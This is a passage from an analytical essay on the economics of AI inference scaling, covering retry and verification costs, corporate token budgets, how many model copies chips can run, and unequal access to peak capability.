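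But a large firm can also book too much capacity. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft about $250 billion "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Zvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company's commitments had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November, with $70.7 billion due by the end of September 2027. Four quarters at the third quarter's revenue would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the amount due. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* estimates that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its commitments. If demand stalls, a small firm that rents by the month can stop paying, and it might be able to rent larger firms' unused capacity at a low price.

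Ord's claim therefore seems half right. Heavier reliance on inference would make it easier for a small firm to develop a competitive model, but harder to sell access to it at a competitive price while chips are scarce. Firms that own the chips would probably be in the best position, whether or not they train the best models.

### Where inference runs

A large training run needs its chips close together. Each group of chips uses its own batch of data to work out how the weights should change, and the groups then combine their results before starting the next step, many thousands of times over. If the connection between the groups is slow, expensive chips spend much of their time waiting. Developers can split a run between sites, but they need very fast links or methods that exchange data less often.

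The weights don't change at deployment, so each group of chips that holds a copy of the model can answer requests without contacting the other groups, which can be in different cities. Even a thousand subagents working on one project mostly exchange text, and a million tokens of English take up only a few megabytes. The chips within a group need fast links to each other, but the group is far smaller than a training cluster.

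Ord concludes that a large shift to inference at deployment would reduce the need for giant data centres. Fifty 20-megawatt sites use as much electricity as one one-gigawatt site, but a developer can place them wherever the grid has spare capacity. The shift wouldn't reduce the total number of chips or power stations the industry needs, and heavier inference could increase it.

Developers still have reasons to build very large sites. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and a company that wants to switch chips between serving and training needs at least some sites large enough for training. Reinforcement learning may loosen this requirement, because the model's attempts at each problem are inference and can run elsewhere, with only the results going back to the site that updates the weights. If capacity spreads out, Ord expects governments to find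 it harder to track new frontier models by watching the largest data centres.

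## Which tasks are worth the highest inference spend?

An expensive run is worth buying if the improvement it brings is worth more than its extra cost. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> be the chance of success and the cost of a cheap run, *p*<sub>2</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> the same for a run at peak capability, and *V* the value of a successful answer. The buyer should choose the peak run when:

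(*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>) × *V* > *c*<sub>2</sub> − *c*<sub>1</sub>

Suppose a cheap run costs $5 and succeeds 20% of the time, while a peak run costs $2,000 and succeeds 50% of the time. The peak run adds 30 percentage points to the chance of success for an extra $1,995, so it is the better choice only if *V* exceeds $6,650. When *V* is between $4,000 and $6,650, the peak run still makes money on average, but the cheap run makes more. For an answer worth $5,000, the average gain is $995 from the cheap run and $500 from the peak run.

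This rule assumes the buyer gets only one run, but a buyer who can recognise a wrong answer can discard it and try again.

### Checking and retrying

A buyer who can retry should compare the two runs by cost-of-pass, *c*/*p*, which is the cost of a run divided by its chance of success. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for independent attempts. In the invented case, a success costs $25 on average with cheap runs and $4,000 with peak runs. Four cheap attempts have a 59% chance of at least one success, compared with 50% for one peak run, and cost at most 1% as much.

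Retrying works well if a model with a 20% success rate has a one-in-five chance on every problem, but it is useless if the model always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the rest.

In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), giving a small model more attempts at base-7 arithmetic helped greatly on some problems and not at all on others. The model solved 8% of three-digit additions on the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts, but it solved no multiplications with seven or more digits in 32 attempts.

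Most tasks probably fall somewhere between. Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *RetryRoute* that when an image-editing model retried an edit it had just failed, it succeeded only 17–53% as often as on a first try. One cheap model passed 67% of edits on the first attempt but only 15% of those it had just failed. Another model passed 45% of the same failures. This happens because some edits are harder than others, and a failure is evidence that the edit is hard. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the same effect in mathematics. Repeated attempts raise the success rate quickly on any single problem but much more slowly across a whole set, because the problems that remain unsolved are those with a tiny chance of success.

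A buyer facing such failures should try the cheap run first and buy the peak run only if it fails. Suppose the cheap model always solves the same 20 problems in 100, and the peak run solves those and 30 more. After a cheap failure, the peak run has a 37.5% chance of success, so it is worth buying if *V* exceeds $5,333. This plan succeeds as often as going straight to the peak run, but costs $1,605 on average instead of $2,000. In one of Cui and colleagues' tests, the point to switch came after a single failure, when another try with the cheap model used about as much computing time per success as a model several times slower.

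### When mistakes go unnoticed

Retrying is less useful if the check sometimes accepts wrong answers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that this limits accuracy however many times the model retries. In the paper's coding tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because beyond that the harm from accepted mistakes outweighed the gain from extra successes.

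Suppose the check in the invented case accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. The first accepted answer is then right 83% of the time with cheap runs and 95% with peak runs. An accepted answer costs about $21 with cheap runs and $3,810 with peak runs. Peak runs are worth it only if accepting a wrong answer instead of a right one would cost the buyer more than about $32,000, which might be true for a bridge design but wouldn't be for a product description.

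Coding agents are poor at checking their own work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 programming requests, in which each request built on the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests checked every step, but the agents never saw the results. On average, they completed 51% of the chains. When agents had to judge whether finished code was correct, they were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

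GPT-6 Astra completed 53% of the chains on an average attempt and 64% at least once in eight attempts. If the attempts had been independent and all the chains equally hard, it would have completed over 99% at least once. A user without the hidden tests also wouldn't know which of the eight attempts to keep. Telling the ten agents only that a request had failed, and giving them one chance to repair it, raised their average completion from 51% to 59%.

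More of the same checking may not help either. *Verification Trap* (2026) considers a model that writes both a program and its tests from the same false premise. Any further programs and tests can share that premise, so the buyer needs a check that doesn't depend on it. Buyers can also take the most common of several answers instead of checking them. Erol and colleagues found that this was rarely worth the cost, though they tested models from 2024 and early 2025.

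### Traits that favour heavy spending

The most obvious trait of tasks worth the highest inference spend is high value, which can come from many people using the same answer. If an answer is worth only $1 to each user, the hypothetical peak run is justified once more than 6,650 people use it.

Long reasoning must also help with the task, or *p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> will be too small. Ord expects the largest gains on methodical work that takes people a long time. If a peak run raised the success rate on an easy task from 95% to 97%, *V* would have to be almost $100,000 to justify the run.

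Expensive checking is a reason to spend more on each attempt. Let *k* be the cost of checking one attempt, so that a success costs (*c* + *k*)/*p*. In the invented case, the two routes cost the same when *k* is $1,325. If a program does the checking for a few cents, the cheap route costs much less per success. If a specialist has to spend $2,000 worth of time on each attempt, a success costs $10,025 by the cheap route and $8,000 by the expensive one. Ord is right that inference helps most where answers are verifiable, but where verification is cheap, the money should usually go on many attempts.

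The same formula covers urgency if *k* is the cost of waiting for one attempt to finish. If every run, cheap or peak, took an hour and the buyer made one attempt at a time, peak runs would be better once an hour's delay cost more than $1,325. But ten cheap attempts run in parallel cost $50 and, if they are independent, have an 89% chance of at least one success within the first hour. So urgency favours peak runs only where parallel attempts are unsuitable, and then only if the peak run isn't much slower.

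### Six kinds of work

These traits point to different ways of spending on different tasks.

| Task | How to check an answer | Who reuses it | Better use of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Proof checker | Later mathematicians | Many attempts, then stronger runs |
| Software vulnerability | Attack on a test copy | All users of the software | Many attempts |
| Chip or code optimisation | Simulation, tests, timing | Every run of the design or program | Many attempts, then stronger runs |
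| Drug discovery | Laboratory work, clinical trials | Every patient treated | Better candidates |
| Litigation | A lawyer's reading, then the ruling | Usually nobody | One strong run |
| AI research | Experiments, often expensive | Later models | Better choice of experiments |

Mathematics has the most reliable check, provided the proof is written in a language such as Lean. Without such a proof, experts have to separate the correct answers from the wrong ones. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a sweep of Erdős problems by Google DeepMind in which only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions, or about one in 15, were "meaningfully correct". If an expert charged $120 an hour and spent an hour on each candidate, the reading alone would cost over $1,800 per correct solution.

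Researchers set very different limits on what a theorem may cost. The agents in *OEIS Open* (2026) could spend $50 on each conjecture about integer sequences in the full set and $200 on each in a smaller set. Adamczewski and Bloom's $300 attempts came to about $10,000 per solved problem, which they think may be modest for an important one. Published costs can also leave out the worst cases. *h1* (2026) compares the cost of successful proofs by its theorem-proving system with the cost of those by another, AlphaProof Nexus. The comparison omits one of the six chosen problems because every attempt by h1 failed, although by Erol and colleagues' measure that is the most expensive result possible. *V* is harder to estimate than cost, since most theorems have no buyer.

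A software vulnerability does have buyers, and a working attack on a test copy is strong evidence that it exists. If a $56 agent run like the one priced earlier had a 1% chance of finding a serious flaw, each flaw would cost $5,600 on average. That could be a bargain for software that millions of people use. The spending is more useful to an attacker, who needs only one flaw, than to a defender, who wants to know that none remain and can't prove it with any number of failed searches.

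Improvements to chips and code are cheap to test and heavily reused. If a company spends $10 million a year running a program, making it 1% faster saves about $100,000 a year, enough to pay for 50 peak runs at $2,000 each. *HDLFORGE* (2026) applies the cheap-first approach to writing Verilog, a language for describing chip circuits. After each attempt by its cheaper stage, it uses signals such as whether the design compiles and how many warnings it produces to decide whether to move to the stronger stage. It treats repeated failure in the same place as a good sign, because the cheaper stage may be closing in on the bug. Cui and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson from repeated failure in image editing. The difference may be that a chip designer's tools show where the fault is, while a rejected image receives little more than a score.

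Tests aren't always cheap, however. Experiments made up most of the bill in METR's NanoGPT trial. Testing is also expensive in AI research more widely, although an improved training method can benefit every later model. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that some people at OpenAI use $7,000 worth of tokens every day. If the figure is at list prices, it probably overstates what the tokens cost OpenAI to produce.

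Drug discovery has an enormous *V* and very expensive checks. If testing a candidate compound in the laboratory cost $10,000, a success in the invented case would cost about $50,000 by the cheap route and $24,000 by the expensive one. Clinical trials cost far more, so even a very large inference bill would be a small part of the total. But it is doubtful that longer reasoning raises the chance of success by much, because a model can't deduce facts about the human body that nobody has measured.

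Litigation looks like the best use of a single peak run. A lawyer can check citations easily, but only the ruling shows whether the argument worked, and by then it is usually too late to try another one. In a $10 million dispute, an extra $1,995 pays for itself if it raises the chance of winning by 0.02 percentage points. No law firm could measure an effect that small, so this break-even test would justify almost any spending on a large case, whether or not it helped. The other side can also buy a peak run, in which case both may pay more and end up with the same odds.

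### What firms let their staff spend

Token budgets show what some employers are willing to pay. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that some software engineers at Apple may use up to $300 of tokens a day, and that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. Both figures look less impressive in earlier reports.

The Apple figure appears to come from an anecdote. Saleem's *Apple Is Now Penalizing Its Internal Teams That Don’t Use Enough AI*, published on the technology site Wccftech on 13 April 2026, reported that Apple's global sourcing teams had a daily budget of up to $300 for Claude. Those teams do business work rather than software engineering, and the article doesn't make clear whether the $300 is per person or per team. It also says that teams that spent far less than their budget were more likely to be refused replacements for departing staff. Epoch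 mentions only "recent reports", so it may have had another source as well.

The Meta figure has a firmer basis. Jyoti Mann first reported the story in The Information in April 2026, describing an internal leaderboard that an employee had built. The total works out at about 700 million tokens per employee over 30 days. Munis (2026) reports in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that the top user used 281 billion tokens, worth more than $1.4 million at $5 per million. The true cost was probably much lower, because agents mostly reread cached text.

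The leaderboard awarded titles such as "Token Legend", and Munis reports that some employees left agents running for hours just to raise their totals. One insider quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *‘Tokenmaxxing’ as a weird new trend* believed Meta's real aim was to collect records of agents at work to train its own coding model. Usage under such incentives is weak evidence of whether the answers were worth their cost.

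Many employers have since set limits:

| Company | Policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Told staff in June that it would limit token use |
| Uber | $1,500 a month per employee for each coding tool |
| Tesla | $200 a week from 6 July, with approval needed to exceed it |
| Accenture | Told staff to stop using AI for basic tasks |

The Information reported that Meta's AI costs had reached billions of dollars, and that Tesla's engineers had often used thousands of dollars of tokens a week before the cap. Willison (2026) writes in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* that Uber had spent its entire annual AI budget in four months, and quotes Bloomberg on the new limit. ITPro reported Accenture's order.

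A cap with an approval process is a rough version of the spending rule, since someone has to argue that an expensive task is worth the money. A flat cap is cruder. Set at Uber's $1,500 a month, it would cover about 27 of the $56 agent runs but not one $2,000 peak run, however valuable the answer.

Spending remains very uneven. SemiAnalysis' *Tokenbudgeting our conversations* cites customer data from Ramp in which firms at the 99th percentile spend almost $90,000 a year per employee, compared with about $7,300 at the 90th. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Token spend breaks budgets*, a developer at a games studio said that $200 a month was still too much for their employer.

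### Does heavy use pay?

Munis quotes Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, who said that his best engineer spends the equivalent of his salary on tokens and is "5x to 10x more productive". If he is right, the engineer costs twice as much, but each unit of work costs 60–80% less. But this is one manager's impression of one exceptional employee. It is also an average across all the spending, while the spending rule concerns the return on the last dollar. The engineer might have achieved nearly as much with half the tokens.

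Broader evidence is much less encouraging. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, so most of the additional code never became an additional product. Downloads didn't rise to match the additional releases.

The cost of checking may explain part of the gap. An engineer at a financial technology company told The Pragmatic Engineer that some developers there spend $500 a day on Claude Code, and that productivity has risen but human code review is now the bottleneck. In the formula, *k* is high and every extra attempt adds to it. A company in that position would probably gain more from fewer, better attempts or better automatic tests than from more code.

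McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found a similar gap at company level. The share of firms with revenue above $1 billion that were scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit was roughly flat at 37%. This is weak evidence against peak spending, because the survey covers all uses of AI, most of which are probably cheap, and a firm can earn a good return on a few expensive runs without a visible change in its profits. Still, the results suggest that most of the value from wider use either hasn't arrived yet or is too small for firms to notice.

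## How many copies can run at peak capability?

A model can work on a task only if chips are free to run it, however much the task is worth. This limit matters most when a new model first appears. People take decades to raise and educate, but a developer can load a finished model onto every suitable chip it controls within days. The number of concurrent copies (instances running at the same time) therefore largely determines how much effect the model has in its first months. A thousand copies of a system as good as a software engineer would be equivalent to one more software company, while ten million would add about a third to the world's roughly 30 million software engineers.

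Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that the resources used to train a powerful model could later run "millions of instances of it", each 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about three times as much computation per token as running it. In a hypothetical case where a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, the same chips could process about 90 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or roughly 10 million a second. At 35 tokens a second per copy, that is about 300,000 copies, and a developer with several times as many chips could run millions. Chips usually work less efficiently when they write text than when they train, which would lower these numbers.

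Ord replies that the number of copies depends on how much inference each task needs. If each task needs 100 times as much, the same chips finish 1% as many tasks a day. When the extra inference is spent on parallel attempts, each task takes up 100 streams, so the chips can run only 1% as many copies. When it is spent on longer reasoning, each task stays in one stream, so the chips can run as many copies as before, but each copy takes 100 times as long to finish a task.

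### Calculation, memory and batches

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much text the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they served a model like Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.6 was about as capable as GPT-5 had been in August 2025. Customers had bought 3.4 million of the Nvidia chips by the end of 2025, and together these had about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

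To run a model, a chip has to do calculations and move numbers from its memory to the circuits that do those calculations. Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can move the numbers. The two jobs can overlap, so the slower one determines how fast the model runs.

A request has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model processes all the input at once. The chips use each weight they fetch from memory on thousands of tokens, so calculation takes longer than fetching. The model stores the results in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. In the second stage, called decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For every token, the chips have to fetch all 500 gigabytes of Kimi's weights and the request's KV cache, which takes longer than the calculation.

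Fetching 500 gigabytes to write a single token for a single user is very wasteful. Providers therefore process many requests together in a batch, so that each fetch of the weights serves all of them. For a batch of *B* requests, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, on a rack of 72 GB200 chips, Epoch AI gives this formula:

time in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5*B* and 869 + 0.5*B*

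The 869 milliseconds go on fetching the weights a thousand times, and the 0.5 on fetching each request's cache. The 1.5 is the time each request takes in calculation. The formula gives these speeds:

| Requests in the batch | Time to finish | Tokens per second, each request | Tokens per second, whole rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 seconds | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 1,090 | 109,000 |
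| 869 | 1.30 seconds | 770 | 667,000 |
| 5,000 | 7.50 seconds | 130 | 667,000 |

Until a batch reaches 869 requests, each added request increases total output substantially and barely slows the others. Beyond that, computing speed limits output, so a larger batch only makes each request take longer.

Real systems run slower than the formula predicts. Epoch compared a fuller version of the formula with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which seems to share K2.6's design, and cut its estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

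### Why long contexts cut capacity

An agent's context, the text it has in view, can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the input roughly quadruples that part of the calculation. The cache also grows, by about 35 kilobytes per token according to Epoch's figures, which comes to 280 megabytes for an 8,000-token request and 4.5 gigabytes for one of 128,000. The chips have to read the whole cache for every token they write.

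Memory capacity can also limit how many copies run at once. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that a system serving a model can have spare computing power and bandwidth but be unable to take more requests because its memory is full. SemiAnalysis notes that long agent conversations can force providers to move caches into slower memory.

The table below shows Epoch AI's estimates for all the GB200 and GB300 chips. The second-to-last column divides them by 35 tokens a second, which Epoch considers roughly the slowest acceptable speed. The last column divides that result by 100, for a mode that uses 100 parallel streams on each task.

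| Input and output per request | Output tokens per second | Streams | Tasks at 100 streams each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 571 million | 5.7 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 171 million | 1.7 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 143,000 |

The input in the last row is 16 times longer than in the first, but capacity is 40 times lower. If a task uses 100 times more tokens in a single growing transcript, the number of copies that can run could therefore fall below Ord's figure of 1% of the original number.

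The figures of 14 million streams and 143,000 tasks depend on several assumptions:

- Every GB200 and GB300 sold by the end of 2025 is installed and working, and serves only this model. None is used for training.
- The other 60% of the world's AI computing power doesn't count.
- The model needs as much computation and memory per token as Kimi K2.6.
- The model processes all 128,000 tokens of input afresh for every 1,000 tokens it writes.
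- Each stream runs at 35 tokens a second without a break, and no rack stands idle.
- All 100 streams on a task have contexts this long and share no cached text.

Some of these assumptions make the result too low. Agents often pause while a tool runs, and other chips can serve models too. The assumption about fresh processing may matter most. Epoch treated every request as a single turn for simplicity, but an agent that caches its transcript has to process only the new text at each step.

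Other assumptions make the estimate too high, since developers need many of the chips for training and the best models are probably larger than Kimi. OpenAI's April 2026 model, GPT-5.5, was priced at 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi. Epoch guesses that OpenAI sells at a 50% gross margin and Moonshot at close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5 about 3.75 times as expensive to run. That would reduce the estimate from 143,000 tasks to 38,000.

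### From streams to agents

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 to 2027 could support 33–171 million concurrent agents using the best models, or billions using efficient open ones (Li and Bye, 2026, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*). High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory built into AI chips, and its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye convert the projected shipments into an equivalent number of GB300 chips, then calculate how many agents those chips could run.

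Extending the May estimate gives a similar number, about 110 million streams. Epoch expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, so two years of growth multiply 14 million streams by about 12. Counting the other chips multiplies that by 2.5, and using a model like GPT-5.5 divides it by 3.75. The agreement may be partly luck, since the May figure leaves out both caching and agents' pauses.

Agents can run around the clock, so even 33 million of them could work as many hours as 139 million people working 40 hours a week. Li and Bye say that agents could easily work more hours than all US knowledge workers do today. They also warn that delays in building data centres could delay the hardware. If each task used 100 agents, between 330,000 and 1.7 million tasks could run at once.

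An hour of an agent's time isn't necessarily worth an hour of a person's. In an earlier study, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers, but cautioned against concluding that 7 million people would lose their jobs, because many tasks are beyond AI however much inference it uses.

### Why AI 2027 has fewer copies

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated that the scenario's leading company could run 300,000 copies in the first quarter of 2027, each producing 230 tokens a second, and 600,000 in the last quarter, each producing 430. His summary gives higher figures than this detailed calculation, about a million copies at 500 words a second.

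These numbers are far smaller than Epoch's 33–171 million because Dean counts only the copies doing research inside one company. He expects the company to have about 15% of the world's computing power at the end of 2027 and to use 6% of that to run AI researchers, or roughly 1% of the world's total. If the rest of the world's chips did the same work equally well, there would be 60 million copies, within Epoch's range.

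The copies are very different, though. Dean's run about 12 times faster than Epoch's minimum speed, with contexts of only 20,000 tokens. He assumes the company will have designed its own inference chip with a memory bandwidth of 720 terabytes a second, more than a rack of 72 GB200s has. He also expects its models to shrink from 10 trillion parameters (weights) to 2 trillion during the year while becoming much more capable. That depends on AI speeding up AI research as the scenario describes, so the figure for the last quarter is much more speculative than the one for the first.

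Dean's forecast of the world's hardware has been reasonably accurate so far. He predicted that the world would have computing power equal to 18 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported just over 15 million in January 2026. His growth rate of 2.25 times a year may be too low, since Epoch AI puts growth since 2022 at about 3.3 times a year. But growth has been slowing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

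### Is demand outrunning supply?

Demand at the time of the May estimate wasn't clearly more than the chips could serve. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together processed about 5 billion tokens a second, including the text their models read. The GB200s and GB300s could have processed that many with a model like Kimi, at least for short and medium contexts.

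Epoch also estimated how many tokens software engineers might use, by extrapolating from two companies to everyone in the profession who uses AI daily. Average use at Meta gave 200 million output tokens a second, well below even the long-context capacity of 500 million. The daily token budget reported for some of Apple's engineers gave 4 billion, but this assumes every engineer uses the full budget. So the evidence that a shortage already existed in May relied heavily on what engineers were allowed to spend, which may be far more than they used.

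The growth rates are more worrying. Google's token traffic and Exponential View's total had both been growing about tenfold a year, compared with 3.4-fold for supply. At those rates, even the lower estimate of engineers' demand would rise from 40% of long-context capacity to all of it in about ten months.

Epoch warns that these comparisons are highly uncertain. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models generating the tokens are, and much of the growth could come from small, cheap ones. Prices also changed over the period, which affects how many tokens people use. More efficient models can reduce demand for large ones by replacing them, or increase it by making new uses worthwhile.

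Token counts also exaggerate the growth in computation, because much of the text agents process is cached, and cached text takes far less calculation than new text. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports figures from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. Agents' token use on OpenRouter grew 14-fold between February and August 2026, but more than 85% of their tokens came from cached text. The cache still fills memory, so the figures are better evidence of a memory shortage than of a shortage of calculating power.

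Supply for agents seems to have grown faster than Epoch expected. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) compares all the AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with those sold a year earlier. Their peak calculating power grew only 2.6 times, compared with 4.6 times for inference capacity. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, the capacity measure assumes a context of 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens per request. This is closer to how agents work than the May estimate was. But when Epoch checked the measure against a GB300 running Kimi K3, the chip delivered only about half the predicted output.

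Growth in inference capacity will probably slow. Replacing an H200, Nvidia's earlier chip, with a GB300 multiplies inference capacity by eight, but moving from the GB300 to its successor, the VR200, multiplies it by only about 2.2. AI companies also can't get much more memory by outbidding other industries, because the four largest AI chip designers already took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

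There are some signs of rationing. By May, Anthropic had cut customers' quotas at peak hours and was encouraging them to work at other times. Its expensive short-term rentals in the third quarter also suggest a shortage. Finance.ua's *ШІ стає дешевшим, але потребує більше ресурсів* quotes an analyst at the asset manager Grayscale who says CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has signed new contracts at higher prices. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), updated in November, says demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. The memory maker Micron expects shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028.

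Prices give mixed evidence of a capacity shortage. Epoch predicted that a shortage would raise the price of tokens from large models while everyday users moved to smaller ones. The price of OpenAI's best model has risen from about $30 per million output tokens in May to $40 now, but the new model is more capable and may need fewer tokens per task. Anthropic, meanwhile, made Opus 5.5 cheaper to use than its predecessor, which would be odd in a severe shortage. Capacity seems tight, but not tight enough to stop companies from competing on price.

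### When a few copies are enough

Scarcity delays a model's impact most when that impact depends on doing many separate tasks. If matching one software engineer took 100 long-context streams, the chips in Epoch's May estimate could do the work of 143,000 engineers at a time. Running day and night at human pace, they would cover the hours of about 600,000 full-time workers, or 2% of the profession. At 3.4 to 4.6 times a year, growth in chips alone would take three to four years to make up for a hundredfold increase in inference per task, though cheaper models would shorten that time.

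If only 1% as many copies of a model can run, it might still have far more than 1% of its potential effect, because the first copies will probably go to the most valuable work.

Some goals need only a small fraction of these copies. Giving 100 streams to each of the 68 Erdős problems in Epoch's test would take 6,800 streams, less than 0.05% of the 14 million. A proof, a serious software flaw or a better way to train models has to be found only once, so a limited supply of copies offers little protection against anyone who wants one such result and controls enough chips to look for it. The largest developers are also gaining capacity faster than everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025.

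Concentrating compute on AI researchers has limits too. Dean keeps his company's AI researchers at 6% of its compute because more of them wouldn't have enough compute for their experiments, which already use 35% by the end of 2027. Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots, so 10,000 copies may explore far fewer ideas than 10,000 people would.

A developer with an urgent goal can run fewer copies at higher speed. With smaller batches, each copy spends less time waiting for the chips to fetch other requests' caches. By Dean's figures, 1,000 of his hypothetical chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The fast copies would produce 93% less text in total, but each would finish in a day the reasoning that takes a slower copy a month.

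## Who can afford peak capability, and what do the others lose?

For a time, almost anyone could use the best AI system in the world. Ord recalls in the 80,000 Hours interview that it cost $20 a month, so a day's access was cheaper than a can of Coke. He repeats Andy Warhol's remark that the president, Liz Taylor and the bum on the corner all drink the same Coke. Ord thinks inference scaling has ended this equal access to AI, because a provider that uses far more computing power on each answer can't keep selling answers at the old price. In his GovAI report, he also declares that the era of "the same or similar AI services" for all users is over, citing OpenAI's subscription at ten times the standard price.

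The range of prices has widened since then. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* listed plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month. The $500 plan costs 25 times as much as the $20 Plus plan. OpenAI also sells a basic plan, Go, which it launched in the US at $8.

### How people are shut out

The gap in quality between these plans is narrower than the gap in price. Plus subscribers can use GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's tools for office work and programming. In September 2026 they couldn't use GPT-6 Pro, a chat mode that runs on Astra, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. Much of the extra money buys more use and higher speed. But with inference scaling, more use can mean more capability, because a larger allowance lets the model make more attempts at a hard problem.

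Customers can't always buy what they need in small amounts. Only the $500 plan includes Astra's fastest mode, and buying credits doesn't unlock it on the cheaper plans, so someone who needs it for one afternoon has to pay for a month.

Usage limits restrict even paying subscribers. Every Pro plan, including the $500 one, has a weekly limit on GPT-6 Pro messages. A subscriber who reaches it may have to wait for it to reset. OpenAI's support staff can't lift the limit, and the credits the company sells cover its work and coding tools, not ordinary chat. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026) writes that when his partner asked what he wanted for Christmas, he thought of AI tokens because he kept running out.

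Governments can deny people access to a model even if those people are willing to pay for it. US export controls kept Claude Fable 5 offline worldwide for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026). In April, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to a short list of partners. The first list included no non-US firms or governments, and Washington intervened when Anthropic wanted to extend it, Anton Leicht notes in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*.

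Anthropic left some American companies off the list too. Leicht's *Cut Off* gives the example of cybersecurity start-ups in San Francisco. OpenAI then restricted its own cybersecurity model in a similar way, and Axios reports that its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also began as a preview for trusted partners. Providers may restrict access for commercial as well as security reasons. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) points out that model companies compete with some of the start-ups that depend on their models.

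A subsidy would help someone who can't afford $100 a month. It would do nothing for a start-up that isn't on a partner list.

### Absolute and relative losses

People without peak capability suffer an absolute loss if they go without an answer that would have helped them, and a relative loss if a rival has a better answer than theirs.

Suppose a patient wants to know whether two medicines are safe to take together. If a free model gives her the right answer, she loses nothing when a richer patient uses a better model. If the free model gets it wrong, she suffers an absolute loss, which ends once a model she can afford gets the answer right. A tenant fighting an eviction, however, may lose even if her model drafts a good defence, because the landlord's model drafted a better case. Better cheap models won't help her if the landlord's model improves by as much.

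Leicht makes the same distinction for countries, which could keep growing richer without the best AI while falling further behind those that have it. He suggests that in cybersecurity and financial trading there may be no "good enough" level of AI, because how capable a model needs to be depends on the adversary's model.

Software security shows how small a lead can decide a contest. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, scattered at random on a difficulty scale from 0 to 100. An attacker and a defender search at the same time, and each finds every flaw up to its own level. The defender repairs the flaws it finds, so the attacker breaks in only if at least one flaw lies between the two levels. If the attacker is *g* points ahead, the chance of that is:

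1 − (1 − *g*/100)<sup>20</sup>

| Defender's level | Attacker's level | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 90 | 0% |
| 90 | 90 | 0% |
| 90 | 91 | 18% |
| 90 | 95 | 64% |
| 50 | 55 | 64% |

A defender whose capability rises from 50 to 90 is no safer if the attacker's rises from 55 to 95, because a five-point lead gives the attacker the same chance of success wherever the two sides are on the scale.

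This invented case assumes that a weaker searcher never finds a flaw that a stronger one misses. At the other extreme, the two sides find flaws independently. If each found 90% of them, the attacker would have an 85% chance of finding at least one that the defender had missed. If the defender found 99% instead, that chance would fall to 17%, so the defender's own capability matters a great deal in this case. Real searches probably fall between the two extremes, since models tend to miss some of the same flaws.

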